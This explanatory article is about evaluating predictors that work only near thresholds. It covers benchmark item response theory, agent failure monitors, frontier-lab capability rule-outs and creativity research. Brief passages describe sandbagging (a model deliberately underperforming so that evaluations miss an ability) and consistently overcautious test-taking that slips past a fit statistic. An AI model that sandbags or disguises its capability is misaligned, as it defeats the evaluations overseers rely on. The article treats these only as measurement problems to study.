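# Evaluating predictors that are informative only in a restricted regime, such as near capability thresholds

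## What it means for a predictor to work only in part of the range

A predictor is a measured quantity that people use to forecast or infer another quantity, the outcome. For example, people use school marks to predict university grades, and a language model's test score to predict how well the model will handle similar work. Many predictors are informative over only part of the range of cases. People usually judge a predictor by averaging over every available case. When the predictor works in only part of the range, that average can make a useful measurement look worthless, or make a measurement look excellent when it fails in the cases people need it for.

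In tests of AI models, for example, a question separates models almost only when success is uncertain. Pall (2026), in *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation*, put 406 questions about Indian financial regulation to twelve language models. All twelve answered 143 of the questions correctly and missed another 5, so those 148 questions did not separate any of the models. A band of 134 questions, a third of the test, supplied 68.9% of its power to tell models apart, measured by how often pairs of models disagreed. *MMGist* (2026) reports a similar pattern for tests that combine images and text. Of 23,250 items tried on twelve models, 49.7% had an average accuracy above 90%. None of the models solved 695 of the items, and manual checks found that 27.8% of those were faulty.

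A regime is a set of cases within which predictor and outcome have one particular relationship, and the regime variable is the quantity that determines whether a case belongs to that set. In Pall's test, the regime consists of the questions that some models get right and others get wrong, and the regime variable is the difficulty of a question relative to the models. A regime can also lie at one end of the range. In *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), language models rated the difficulty of graduate economics problems from 1 to 10 without solving them. The ratings identified the very hardest problems, but among the rest they were barely related to the models' own success rates.

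The slope of a relationship is the average change in the outcome for each unit of change in the predictor. The correlation, written r, is that slope after rescaling both quantities to a standard deviation of one, so it runs from −1 to 1 whatever the original units. Its square is the explained variance, the share of the outcome's variation that a straight-line prediction accounts for, so a correlation of 0.8 explains 64% of the variation. Narrowing the range of the predictor lowers the correlation even where the slope stays the same. Analysts can mistake this effect, called range restriction, for a change of regime. A pooled correlation covers all cases, while a within-regime correlation covers only those inside the regime.

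### Capability thresholds and policy thresholds

The word "threshold" has two senses in AI evaluation. A capability threshold is the level of ability at which a model begins to succeed at a given task. It is a property of the model and the task, and it is usually blurred because success rates climb from near zero to near one over a range of ability. A policy threshold is a level of dangerous capability at which a developer's safety policy or a law imposes extra duties. Developers or lawmakers choose this level and can change it.

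The two are easy to confuse because most developers write "capability threshold" when they mean the line in the policy. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by the evaluation organisation METR, found such lines in nine of the twelve company policies then published. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to define and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk, and the European Union's Code of Practice commits signatories to measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not yet reached.

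Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model at the High level needs safeguards before release, and a model that crosses into the Critical level needs them during development as well. On 7 August, OpenAI wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level for its unreleased model Astra, and that it was pausing internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security controls. After further testing, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) placed the model at Critical on 1 September, the first to reach that level. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, had reported in August that the company was rewriting the framework that defines these levels. According to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*, the next model with that rating went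 to a small group of vetted customers in November.

Forecasts and measurements matter most to decisions near both kinds of threshold, because that is where they can change the decision. A forecast can affect whether someone hands a task to a model only when the result is uncertain, which it isn't if the model always succeeds or always fails. Likewise, a moderate measurement error can put a model on the wrong side of the Critical level if the model is close to it, but changes no duty if the model is far below.

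The two thresholds can differ, though, and a test that is informative near one can be useless near the other. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of building exploits from known software flaws. That score puts Astra above the capability threshold for those tasks, but it doesn't show where the model stands relative to the Critical level, which concerns previously unknown flaws in many well-defended systems. To judge that, OpenAI also used expert-led assessments, in which Astra found new flaws in a hardened browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks.

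### How averaging dilutes a local relationship

Suppose that a share p of all cases lies inside the regime, that predictor and outcome correlate there at r, and that outside it they do not correlate at all. Suppose also that the predictor has the same mean and standard deviation inside and outside, and that the same holds for the outcome. The covariance of two quantities is the average product of their deviations from their means. Inside the regime it equals r times the two standard deviations; outside it equals zero. Averaged over all cases it is therefore p times r times the two standard deviations, and dividing by those standard deviations gives

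pooled correlation = p × within-regime correlation.

If a tenth of the cases fall in the regime and the correlation there is 0.8, the pooled correlation is 0.08. Explained variance scales with the square of the fraction of cases in the regime, so it drops a hundredfold, from 64% to 0.64%. An analyst who saw only the pooled figure would probably discard the predictor.

The analyst might not even notice that there was anything to discard. The standard approximation for the number of cases needed to distinguish a correlation r from zero is

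n = ((1.96 + 0.84) / arctanh r)² + 3,

where 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level and 0.84 to 80% power, meaning that the test detects a true correlation of that size in four samples out of five. For r = 0.08 the formula gives about 1,220 cases. For r = 0.8 it gives about 10, and since one case in ten falls inside the regime, an analyst would have to draw about 100 cases overall to get them. The table repeats the calculation for other shares, with the within-regime correlation held at 0.8.

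| Share of cases in the regime | Pooled correlation | Cases needed when pooling | Cases to draw for about 10 inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.04 | 4,900 | 200 |
| 10% | 0.08 | 1,220 | 100 |
| 25% | 0.20 | 190 | 40 |
| 50% | 0.40 | 47 | 20 |

These figures are rough because the formula assumes that both quantities are normally distributed, which is only approximately true for a mixture of two regimes. Ten cases can also show only that the correlation differs from zero, and are too few to estimate it precisely. With an observed value of 0.8, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.34 to 0.95.

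More important, an analyst gets the saving only by knowing where the regime lies before looking at the outcomes. If an analyst splits 100 cases in which predictor and outcome are unrelated into ten groups of ten, the chance that at least one group shows a "significant" correlation at the 5% level is about 40%. An analyst who finds a regime by searching therefore needs a fresh sample to confirm it.

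The assumption of equal means and variances matters too. If the outcome's standard deviation is twice as large inside the regime as outside, with everything else unchanged, the pooled correlation in the example rises from 0.08 to about 0.14, still far below the 0.8 found within the regime. Unequal means have a much larger effect and can produce a high pooled correlation even when there is no local relationship.

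### A high pooled correlation with no local information

Suppose 45% of cases are certain failures with a predictor value of −1, and another 45% are certain successes with a value of +1. The remaining 10% are near the threshold, where half succeed and half fail, and the predictor stays near 0 regardless of the outcome. If failure is coded as −1 and success as +1, the predictor and the outcome both have a mean of zero, the outcome has a variance of 1, the predictor has a variance of 0.9, and their covariance is 0.9. The pooled correlation is 0.9 divided by the square root of 0.9, or about 0.95, and the explained variance is 90%. Among the cases near the threshold, however, the correlation is zero, so the predictor does not help distinguish successes from failures there.

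In both examples, as in general, the pooled covariance equals the average covariance within groups plus the covariance between the groups' means. The groups in the dilution example had equal means, so only the first term contributed, shrunk by the factor p. Here the first term is zero, and the whole 0.9 comes from the difference between the means of the easy cases and the hopeless ones.

A real example comes from research on coding agents, which are language models that edit files and run tests to repair software. Several teams have built monitors that read an agent's run in progress and predict whether it will fail. Researchers usually evaluate these monitors by AUROC, the probability that a monitor gives a randomly chosen failed run a higher risk score than a randomly chosen successful one. Random guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect monitor scores 1.

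*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) shows how a score can have a high pooled AUROC without distinguishing between runs of the same task. In its example, an agent attempted two repair tasks from the Django web framework ten times each, solving one nine times and the other once. If every run gets its task's failure rate as its score, regardless of what happened in that run, the AUROC over the 20 runs is 0.90. Within either task it is 0.50, because all ten runs have the same score. On about 80,000 recorded runs, the same kind of score reached a pooled AUROC of 0.945.

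The pooled figure comes out this way because it is a weighted average of the AUROC within tasks, with weight w, and the AUROC across tasks, with weight 1 − w. Here w is the share of failed–successful pairs in which the same model attempted the same task. It was at most 0.07% in the corpora for which Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues report it. A monitor can therefore have a high pooled AUROC while performing at chance within every task, and becoming perfect within every task would raise that AUROC by about 0.0003 if nothing else changed.

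Monitors that read a model's run can predict its outcome less well than a difficulty score that ignores the run. *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (Shi and Assunção, 2026) trained such monitors on runs by seven models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues. Across all runs, the monitors had an AUROC of about 0.62, against 0.92 for a score based only on how often other models failed the issue. When the comparison was limited to runs of the same issue by different models, their AUROC was still about 0.60, but this mostly reflected differences between the models, since it was 0.68 to 0.69 when the weaker model had failed and 0.42 when the stronger one had. The monitors' scores added no measurable predictive value to issue difficulty and model identity. The evidence comes mainly from one benchmark and one agent framework, with one attempt per model and issue.

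The pooled figure is still valid as information about tasks, and Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found that knowing which tasks were hard helped in dividing a fixed computing budget among them. In their simulations, however, stopping runs early when they were predicted to fail helped only once the AUROC within tasks reached roughly 0.84 to 0.93, and early monitors scored between 0.50 and 0.55.

Researchers in language technology had run into this problem years before. They trust automatic metrics for machine translation when the metrics' scores correlate with human ratings of translation systems. *Tangled up in BLEU* (2020) showed that one or two systems far worse than the rest can inflate that correlation, regardless of how well the metric matches human ratings of the others. *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics* (Deutsch, Dror and Roth,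 2022) examined text summarization systems with small differences in score, since researchers usually have to choose between systems like these. Among them, ROUGE, a widely used metric, had a near-zero correlation with human judgment.

### What to ask of a partial predictor

Evaluating such a predictor requires knowing where its regime lies, and the measured range can depend on how many times each model attempts each task. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found both successes and failures in only 22% to 41% of the model–task pairs they examined. If a model solves a task with probability q, the chance of seeing both results in n attempts is 1 − qⁿ − (1 − q)ⁿ. When q is 0.9, that chance is about 34% with four attempts and 65% with ten. Some pairs that appear to always succeed or always fail would therefore show mixed results if the model made more attempts.

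A predictor that works only in part of the range can guide a decision only if we can tell beforehand whether a new case falls inside that part. A regime identified after the outcomes are known may still explain past results. Pall labelled each question easy, medium or hard by counting the reasoning steps it required, and the labels predicted actual difficulty for only three of the twelve models. One model did better on the hard questions than on the easy ones.

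The strength of the relationship inside the regime also matters, and can be measured by a correlation or, for probability forecasts, by a scoring rule. Even when a regime is real and easy to recognise, the relationship inside it can be too weak to act on, as with the early monitors of coding agents.

Last, the relationship has to hold for new inputs and for people or models that have reason to react to it. In one corpus of runs by Llama models in the SWE-agent framework, the AUROC within tasks rose from 0.52 after two turns to 0.65 after twenty, by which point more than half the runs had dropped out. In another corpus, with a different model and framework, it stayed at chance throughout, and Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues could not trace the difference to the features their predictors used. Adaptation, a change in behaviour caused by the measurement or its consequences, is harder to test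 for because it may begin only once the result has consequences. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* lists one form, sandbagging, among the capabilities that need further research. A model that sandbags deliberately performs below its ability, so a low score no longer shows that the ability is missing.

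## Test questions that are informative only near a model's ability

Item response theory, a set of statistical methods that psychologists developed for scoring exams, explains why more than a third of Pall's questions failed to separate any of the twelve models. The theory treats each answer as evidence about the test-taker's ability and includes a formula for how much evidence a question can supply at each level of ability. Here the answer is the predictor, the ability is the outcome, and the regime variable is the distance between the ability and the question's difficulty.

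The theory places test-takers and questions on a single scale. A test-taker has an ability, written θ, and a question has a difficulty, written b. Nobody can observe either one directly, so analysts infer both from a table showing who answered which questions correctly. The difficulty of a question is the ability at which a test-taker has an even chance of getting it right. Around that point the probability of a correct answer, P, follows an S-shaped logistic curve:

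P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))).

The question's discrimination, a, sets how steeply the curve climbs. With a = 1, the chance of success is 50% when ability equals difficulty, 73% when ability is one unit higher, 95% at three units higher and 99.3% at five. It rises from 10% to 90% over about 4.4 units of ability, or half that distance with a = 2.

The one-parameter version of item response theory gives every question the same discrimination, while the two-parameter version lets each question have its own. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, fitted the theory's curves to the answers of 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks. Discrimination varied about tenfold within every benchmark, so they used the two-parameter version. METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, comes from a similar curve.

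### How much one answer reveals

Fisher information measures how precisely an answer pins down the ability. Let u be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The logarithm of the probability that the curve assigns to the observed answer is

u ln P + (1 − u) ln(1 − P).

As ability rises, P changes at the rate aP(1 − P). The expression above therefore changes at the rate a(u − P), which is the discrimination multiplied by the gap between the actual and the expected result. Fisher information is the variance of that rate. Since u is a yes-or-no outcome, u − P has variance P(1 − P), and so

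I(θ) = a²P(1 − P).

The product P(1 − P) reaches its maximum of one quarter when P is one half. When success is almost certain, a correct answer barely changes the estimate of ability because it was expected, and a wrong answer would change it a lot but is rare. When the odds are about even, either answer changes the estimate appreciably.

Information adds up across questions, and the standard error of the estimated ability is one divided by the square root of the total information (Balkır, Pernthaller and colleagues, 2026, *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items*). The table applies this to the one-parameter case with a = 1.

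| Distance between ability and difficulty | Information per question | Questions needed to equal one matched question | Standard error after 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 1.3 | 0.23 |
| 3 | 0.045 | 5.5 | 0.47 |
| 5 | 0.0066 | 38 | 1.23 |

The regime therefore has no sharp boundary. A question whose difficulty is one unit from the model's ability is still nearly as informative as a matched one, while one five units away is close to useless. Raising the discrimination, a, makes the information peak higher but narrower. At matched difficulty, a question with a = 2 supplies four times as much information as one with a = 1, but three units away it supplies only 0.010, compared with 0.045 for the a = 1 question.

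Guessing makes hard questions even less informative about weak models. A model that picks at random among four options is right a quarter of the time, so a weak model's correct answer may be luck. *Laplace-PSN-IRT* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) gives a more general formula that accounts for guessing. With a = 1 and a guessing rate of 25%, the information when ability equals difficulty drops from 0.25 to 0.15. It is 0.033 when ability is three units above difficulty and about 0.006 when ability is three units below.

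### Choosing questions to suit the model

Questions near a model's ability give the most precise estimate of it, but the analyst doesn't know that ability in advance. Adaptive testing, which educational testers already use, works around this by refining the estimate after each answer. The testing program starts with a guess at the ability and asks the question that is most informative at that level. It then updates the estimate and chooses the next question the same way, until the standard error is small enough or the budget runs out.

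In *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025) used the method on models during training, when ability changes fastest. They fitted two-parameter curves to the results of 102 language models on six benchmarks, including HellaSwag, a test of commonsense reasoning. They then simulated a training run of 50 checkpoints, or saved copies of the model, in which ability rose steadily from −7 to +7. The most informative HellaSwag questions were very easy at the start of the run and very difficult at the end, so no small fixed set would have suited the whole run. The program's choice of questions shifted in the same way on real checkpoints of OLMo1-7B.

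Hofmann and colleagues compared adaptive with random question selection on between 61 and 94 checkpoints from each of six models. They measured how far a model's rank on one benchmark differed from its rank on another benchmark of the same skill, and how much scores fluctuated between successive checkpoints. With ten questions per benchmark, adaptive selection reduced the average difference in rank from 20.0 places to 10.1. With 500 questions, it reduced the difference only slightly, from 9.1 to 8.3. It also reduced the index of fluctuation from 29.0 to 10.7 with ten questions and from 10.2 to 4.9 with 500. Fifty adaptive questions gave better results on both measures than 500 random ones.

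Part of the gain came from the scoring alone. When Hofmann and colleagues kept the ten questions random but scored models by estimated ability instead of percentage correct, the rank difference fell to 14.1. The index of fluctuation fell from 29.0 to 18.2, more than half of the drop with the full method. The new scoring reduced fluctuation much less in longer tests. With 100 random questions the index fell only from 19.8 to 17.8, and with 500 it rose slightly. Most of the improvement in those tests came from matching questions to the model, as expected if matched questions are more informative.

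The number of questions needed varied too. Hofmann and colleagues tried stopping once the standard error fell below the average gap between neighbouring models on a public leaderboard. OLMo1-7B then needed about 20 questions early in training and more than 80 midway. To rank several models at once, Balkır and colleagues stopped testing each model once its place relative to its neighbours was clear. With 2% of the questions, their rankings had a rank correlation of 0.75 with those from complete tests, compared with about 0.62 for the same number of randomly selected questions. Fitting the curves takes extra work, which the shorter tests make up for only after about 70 model evaluations on a dataset.

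### Floors and ceilings

A ceiling effect occurs when a test is so easy for the models that their scores bunch near the maximum, and a floor effect occurs when it is so hard that they bunch near the minimum. Ceiling effects are common on safety benchmarks because many models now refuse nearly all openly harmful requests. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, 2026) reports that 67 of 77 models responded safely to more than 95% of the 1,000 hostile dialogues in the Anthropic Red Team benchmark.

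The estimated abilities of those 67 models still ranged from 1.19 to 6.06, and Spagliardi and colleagues take this as evidence that the method separates models with similar raw scores. But the estimates are imprecise for models with almost no unsafe answers. A score of 0.999 on 1,000 questions means a single unsafe answer. If all the questions had equal difficulty and a = 1, the standard error for that model would be about one unit, compared with 0.16 for a model scoring 0.957. The test could distinguish those two models, but it could hardly rank several models that had each given only one or two unsafe answers.

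Mandujano Reyes counted how many of 29,309 questions from eleven benchmarks, answered by twelve models, had almost no information (less than 0.0001). The share depended heavily on the ability at which he calculated the information.

| Level of ability among the twelve models | Questions with near-zero information |
|---|---|
| Lowest | 70.2% |
| 25th percentile | 20.9% |
| Median | 44.4% |
| 75th percentile | 63.4% |
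| Highest | 88.0% |

On these estimates, only about one question in eight helps to measure the strongest model, the one that evaluators are usually most interested in.

When many questions contribute nothing, a few well-chosen ones can replace the full test. On AIR-Bench 2024, a safety benchmark of 5,694 questions, Spagliardi and colleagues ranked models using six adaptively chosen questions per model, and the result correlated at 0.91 with the full ranking. Six random questions per model gave a correlation of 0.73. Random selection did equally well on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, and better on SafetyBench, which has 11,435 multiple-choice questions. On SafetyBench, random selection reached a correlation of 0.90 after about 556 questions, while adaptive selection had reached only 0.82 after 3,000.

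Fonseca Rivera and colleagues likewise found that the advantage of adaptive selection shrinks as the test grows. On three of their eight benchmarks, ten adaptively chosen questions estimated the full score with 18% to 34% less error than ten random ones. With 50 questions, random selection matched or beat adaptive selection on five of the eight.

### When the estimate or the curve is wrong

A wrong first guess at a model's ability usually does limited harm. If the guess is three units too low, the first questions give less than a fifth of the information that questions at the right level would. But the model answers them correctly, the estimate rises, and harder questions follow. The error matters more in a very short test, or when the program has picked questions with high discrimination, because those questions are informative only in a narrow range that may not include the model's ability.

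Errors in the curves are harder to avoid because the program treats each question's difficulty and discrimination as known. It also favours high discrimination, so it tends to select questions whose discrimination was overestimated by chance. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues measured this by fitting the curves separately on two halves of their models. The 25 questions with the highest discrimination in the first half retained 28% of it in the second on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, and 38% on HarmBench. Because information depends on a², a question that retains 28% of its discrimination has about 8% of the peak information the analyst expected. The reported standard error would then be less than a third of the true one. Adding priors that pull extreme values towards the average raised the retained share to 68% and 76%, respectively.

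A question's difficulty can also be uncertain. When Mandujano Reyes averaged each question's information over the plausible values of its difficulty, the share of questions with near-zero information fell from 88.0% to 6.5% at the highest ability and from 70.2% to 9.3% at the lowest. This drop showed that the fitted difficulties were too uncertain to identify which questions were uninformative, not that averaging had made the questions more informative.

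That uncertainty affected which questions were selected. The 200 questions that were most informative under the single best estimate gave a ranking that correlated at 0.53 with the full ranking. Averaging raised the correlation to 0.77, but random questions reached 0.86 to 0.88. Mandujano Reyes notes that the comparison somewhat favours random selection, because the full ranking came from the same fitted curves and almost any reasonable sample can reproduce it.

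He also concludes that only 2 of the 66 pairs of models are distinguishable with 95% confidence. This is hard to accept, because with 29,309 questions, the standard error of the difference between two models' percentages correct is at most about 0.4 points. The intervals are probably wide partly because of how he approximated the uncertainty.

Another problem arises when a new model is stronger than every model used to fit the curves. Hofmann and colleagues point out that every question no earlier model solved receives the same maximum difficulty, so the test soon reaches these questions and cannot rank them by difficulty. A developer testing its most capable model is in this position almost by definition, unless it refits the curves with new results.

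The assumption of a single ability can fail too. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues needed three abilities to describe their eight benchmarks. A single "safety ability" would hide the fact that models that scored well on HarmBench, where the safe response is to refuse, tended to score badly on OR-Bench-Hard, where the right response is to answer a harmless question that looks harmful.

A person-fit statistic can catch a bad fit for an individual model by flagging improbable patterns of answers, such as failing easy questions while passing hard ones. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested it on models they had instructed to act overly cautious during the test. The statistic flagged at least 80% of runs when the instruction applied to only some of the questions, but about 35% when it applied to all of them. A model that is equally cautious throughout looks like an ordinary model with a different ability,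 so to catch it they had to compare the result with an earlier estimate of the same model's ability.

### Ruling out a dangerous capability

To apply a policy threshold, a developer mainly needs to know whether a model is below it. Developers often test this with tasks easier than the dangerous capability itself. If a model fails them despite a serious effort to bring out its ability, it presumably lacks the harder capability too. Passing them doesn't show that the model has crossed the threshold, but it removes the reason to believe that it hasn't.

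Fisher information only partly captures the value of such a test. When a model fails every task, the score gives little information about its exact ability but is good evidence that the ability is below the level of the tasks. A perfect score gives just as little information about exact ability, which could be anywhere above that level. The test can therefore rule out a capability only at the low end of the scale, before models start to pass.

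Anthropic reached that point in February with Claude Opus 4.6. Under the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, a model crosses the AI R&D-4 threshold if it can fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) acknowledges that the model had roughly reached the scores set in advance as the limit for easily ruling this out. In a passage reproduced in The Memo's *Special edition* (2026), the card states that most of the automated evaluations "no longer provide useful evidence for ruling out ASL-4 level autonomy". ASL-4 is the policy's next safety level. The LessWrong post *when the evaluator becomes the evaluated* highlights one test in which the model, using an experimental set of tools, achieved a 427-fold speed-up on a task with a 100-fold threshold.

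Anthropic replaced the scores with staff impressions of how the model handled long, complex work and a survey of 16 employees. None of the 16 believed Opus 4.6 could fully automate an entry-level research or engineering role with existing or near-future tools, though some thought sufficiently powerful tools would bring it close. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, an outside assessment of Anthropic's argument, confirms that the determination rested primarily on this survey because most of the autonomy tests had saturated. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, agreed with the decision to release the model under the existing safety level but thought the process for making such decisions had broken down.

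The survey addresses the policy's question more directly than a speed-up on a short task does. But nobody has a fitted curve for employees' judgments, so we can't say at what level of model ability those judgments stop being reliable. Sixteen colleagues who use the same model at the same company may also share blind spots.

Anthropic also accepted the requirements that apply above the AI R&D-4 threshold, while maintaining that Opus 4.6 had not crossed it. This is sensible when measurements can no longer show which side of the threshold a model is on, because less then depends on the answer. When Anthropic released the previous model, Opus 4.5, it promised that every more capable frontier model would come with a sabotage risk report meeting the AI R&D-4 standard. Such a report sets out how a model with misaligned goals could cause harm and what safeguards are in place. Anthropic published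 one for Opus 4.6 on 10 February, and the model already ran under the security level that the threshold requires.

In the same system card, Opus 4.6 had saturated all of Anthropic's cyber evaluations, scoring about 100% on the hacking benchmark Cybench when it had 30 attempts at each task. This did not affect any rule-out, since the policy set no formal cyber threshold, but Anthropic acknowledged that it could no longer use those tests to track progress. A biological weapons trial with experts was not yet saturated. The protocols written with the model's help contained critical errors that made them unworkable, and Anthropic ruled out the relevant threshold on that basis, although less clearly than it would have liked.

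By May, Anthropic was arguing partly by comparing its models. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 concludes that the model does not advance the capability frontier beyond the company's most capable model. Such a comparison doesn't require an absolute measure of danger, but any mistake in the earlier judgment about the stronger model carries over. It also requires tests on which the two models still score differently.

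### Measuring ability after saturation

Developers can write harder tests, but writing and checking them takes time. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) cites a survey that found signs of saturation in nearly half of 60 widely used benchmarks, and examines whether the old tests still hold usable information. Two models that solve the same task may solve it in different ways, and the transcripts of their reasoning, messages and tool use preserve those differences.

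The researchers simulated saturation using past models. For each half-year, they took the models of the preceding half-year as references and selected the questions that the three strongest references had all answered correctly. Their methods used only correct solutions to these easy questions to predict each new model's ability, as measured by item response theory, on the remaining, harder questions.

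The most accurate method had a language model compare transcripts in pairs and judge which showed more ability. Across 16 models from late 2025 and early 2026, its mean squared error was 0.26, which is a typical error of about 0.5 units of ability. A baseline that gave every new model the average ability of the reference models had a mean squared error of 1.37, or a typical error of about 1.2 units. Scoring transcripts one at a time or using features such as their length gave mean squared errors between 0.86 and 1.01. However, the baseline is easy to beat because new models tend to be stronger than old ones. Comparing the method with a forecast that continued this trend would have been a harder test of what the transcripts add.

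The improvement was statistically significant only in coding and cybersecurity, where the tasks involve many steps and tool use. Hiding the models' reasoning raised the error three- to fourfold in coding, cybersecurity and science. This is a practical problem because developers of closed models usually withhold the reasoning. Even without it, pairwise judging beat the baseline for all six closed models tested on coding.

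The method failed on the first models in this dataset that reasoned at length before answering, which developers released in early 2025. On mathematics, the mean squared error was 6.20 for five of these models, compared with 0.24 for three conventional models from the same period. Removing the reasoning text cut the error only to 3.37, and that reduction was not statistically significant. As *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* suggests, a change in the relationship between how a model writes and what it can do seems a more likely explanation than greater ability alone, because the error for the later models did not grow as they pulled further ahead of the references. The judge placed the reasoning models 2.1 to 3.0 units below their measured ability, and an error in that direction could lead a developer to rule out a capability that the model already has.

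## How to test for a breakpoint: intelligence and creativity

Item response theory gives a formula for the range over which a test question is informative. Most predictors have no such formula, so researchers must use data to find out whether and where a relationship changes. For example, psychologists have argued for more than fifty years over the threshold hypothesis, the claim that intelligence predicts creativity only up to an IQ of about 120. IQ scores have a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15 in the general population, so roughly 9% of people score above 120.

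Most studies of the hypothesis measure creative potential, meaning how well people produce ideas on short tests. In the alternate uses task, for example, people have a couple of minutes to list uses for an everyday object such as an umbrella. Scorers count the ideas for a fluency score or rate their originality. IQ is both the predictor and the regime variable, and the breakpoint is the IQ at which the slope changes. In the strict version of the hypothesis, the slope above the breakpoint is zero, while looser versions require only that it be smaller than the slope below.

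For decades researchers tested the hypothesis by dividing people at IQ 120 and calculating the correlation in each group. They counted a lower correlation in the upper group as support. But range restriction normally lowers the correlation there even if the slope is the same for everyone.

### Range restriction

A correlation equals the slope multiplied by the predictor's standard deviation and divided by the outcome's. The standard deviation of IQ, the predictor here, is much smaller among people above 120 than in the whole population.

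Suppose that a single straight line describes everyone, with the same scatter around it at every IQ. Let r be the correlation in the whole population, and let u be the standard deviation of IQ in the selected group divided by that in the whole population. If we rescale both quantities to a standard deviation of one, the line has slope r and the scatter around it has variance 1 − r². In the selected group the outcome then has variance r²u² + 1 − r², and the correlation is

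r in the selected group = r·u / √(1 − r² + r²u²).

Suppose the correlation is 0.40 in the whole population and IQ is normally distributed. The standard deviation among people above 120 is then about 6.1 points instead of 15, so the ratio u is 0.405. The numerator is 0.40 × 0.405 = 0.162 and the denominator is √(0.84 + 0.16 × 0.164) = 0.931, which gives a correlation of about 0.17. Below 120, u is 0.85 and the correlation is 0.35. The old test compares these two correlations, so it would indicate a threshold in a population that has none.

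In a random sample of 300 people, about 27 would score above 120, and a true correlation of 0.17 among them would be significant in only about one sample in seven. A researcher who looked for a significant correlation below 120 and a non-significant one above it would wrongly confirm the hypothesis in most of the other samples. Requiring the two correlations to differ significantly is stricter but would still produce a false threshold in about 14% of samples of 300. With 3,000 people, the share would rise to more than 80%, because a larger sample measures the difference caused by range restriction more precisely.

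Comparing slopes avoids this problem, because selecting people by their score on the predictor doesn't change the slope if the relationship is linear. But a study that recruited only creative people would distort the slope, because it selects people by the outcome.

Weiss, Steger and colleagues (2020) raise further objections to the old test in *A Reappraisal of the Threshold Hypothesis of Creativity and Intelligence*. No theory explains why the cut-off should be 120, so researchers can try several until one supports the hypothesis. Intelligence tests also contain few questions that separate very able people, so high scores are less precise. If that imprecision grows towards the top of the scale, the slope itself will flatten there, so comparing slopes won't solve the problem.

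### Fitting a line with a bend

Segmented regression fits a line that can change direction once. Its equation is

creativity = β₀ + β₁·IQ + β₂·max(0, IQ − ψ) + error,

where ψ is the breakpoint. The last term before the error, often called a hinge, is zero for everyone below ψ and grows by one for each IQ point above it. The slope is therefore β₁ below the breakpoint and β₁ + β₂ above it. Because the hinge starts from zero, the two lines meet at ψ and the prediction doesn't jump. Under the strict threshold hypothesis β₁ is positive and β₂ equals −β₁, so the two cancel above the breakpoint.

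If we knew ψ, this would be an ordinary regression with two predictors. Since we don't, the simplest procedure is to try many values. The analyst sets ψ to 90, say, fits the other three coefficients by least squares, and records how much variation the line leaves unexplained. The analyst then repeats this for 91, 92 and so on, and keeps the value that leaves the least. The search usually skips breakpoints in the top and bottom 5% of scores, where a handful of people could determine a slope. Some software instead starts from a guess and improves it step by step, which is faster but can settle on a breakpoint that fits better than nearby values but isn't the best overall.

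The estimated breakpoint needs a confidence interval. One way to get it is to draw new samples of the same size from the participants, with replacement, and repeat the whole search in each. The middle 95% of the resulting breakpoints form the interval, which can be very wide. In a sample from the United Arab Emirates, one recent study estimated the breakpoint at 100, with an interval of about 76 to 124, which covers almost every proposed value.

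The interval estimates where the break is, assuming there is one. It doesn't show whether the slope changes at all. The search returns a breakpoint for any data, even data from a perfectly straight line, and a gentle curve can produce a fairly stable one.

### Testing a break whose location is unknown

Checking whether β₂ differs significantly from zero at the chosen breakpoint gives too many false alarms at the usual 5% level, as in any search for a regime. If β₂ is zero, the hinge term drops out of the equation, and every value of ψ gives the same straight line. The search then picks whichever value makes the chance fluctuations look most like a bend.

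The Davies test, named after a statistician who worked on this problem, corrects for the search. The analyst calculates the test statistic for β₂ at several evenly spaced candidate breakpoints and notes M, the largest absolute value. The analyst also adds up how much the statistic rises and falls from one candidate to the next, which gives V. An approximate upper limit for the p-value is

2 × [Φ(−M) + V·e^(−M²/2) / √(8π)],

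where Φ(−M) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below −M. The first term is the ordinary test, and the second is the price of searching. Suppose the statistic starts at 0, climbs to 2.5 and returns to 0, so that M is 2.5 and V is 5. The ordinary p-value is 0.012, but the corrected one is about 0.10.

Bootstrap tests do the same by simulation. The analyst fits a straight line and generates artificial data sets in which that line is true. In the "wild" version, each person's simulated creativity score is the line's prediction for them plus or minus their actual deviation from it, with the sign chosen at random. This preserves any differences in scatter between people with low and high IQs. The analyst then runs the entire breakpoint search on each artificial data set and records the largest statistic. The p-value is the share of data sets, counting the real one, whose largest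 statistic is at least as large as the one from the real data.

### Gradual change

A relationship can also flatten gradually. The simplest way to model this is to add a squared IQ term to the straight-line model. A spline, which joins several short curves smoothly, can follow more complicated shapes. If the true relationship is a gentle curve, a line with a bend may fit much better than a straight line even though nothing in particular happens at the breakpoint. Sorjonen, Ingre and Melin (2019), in *Threshold-like associations as a function of disturbance*, therefore recommend comparing the fit of a curve with that of a broken line.

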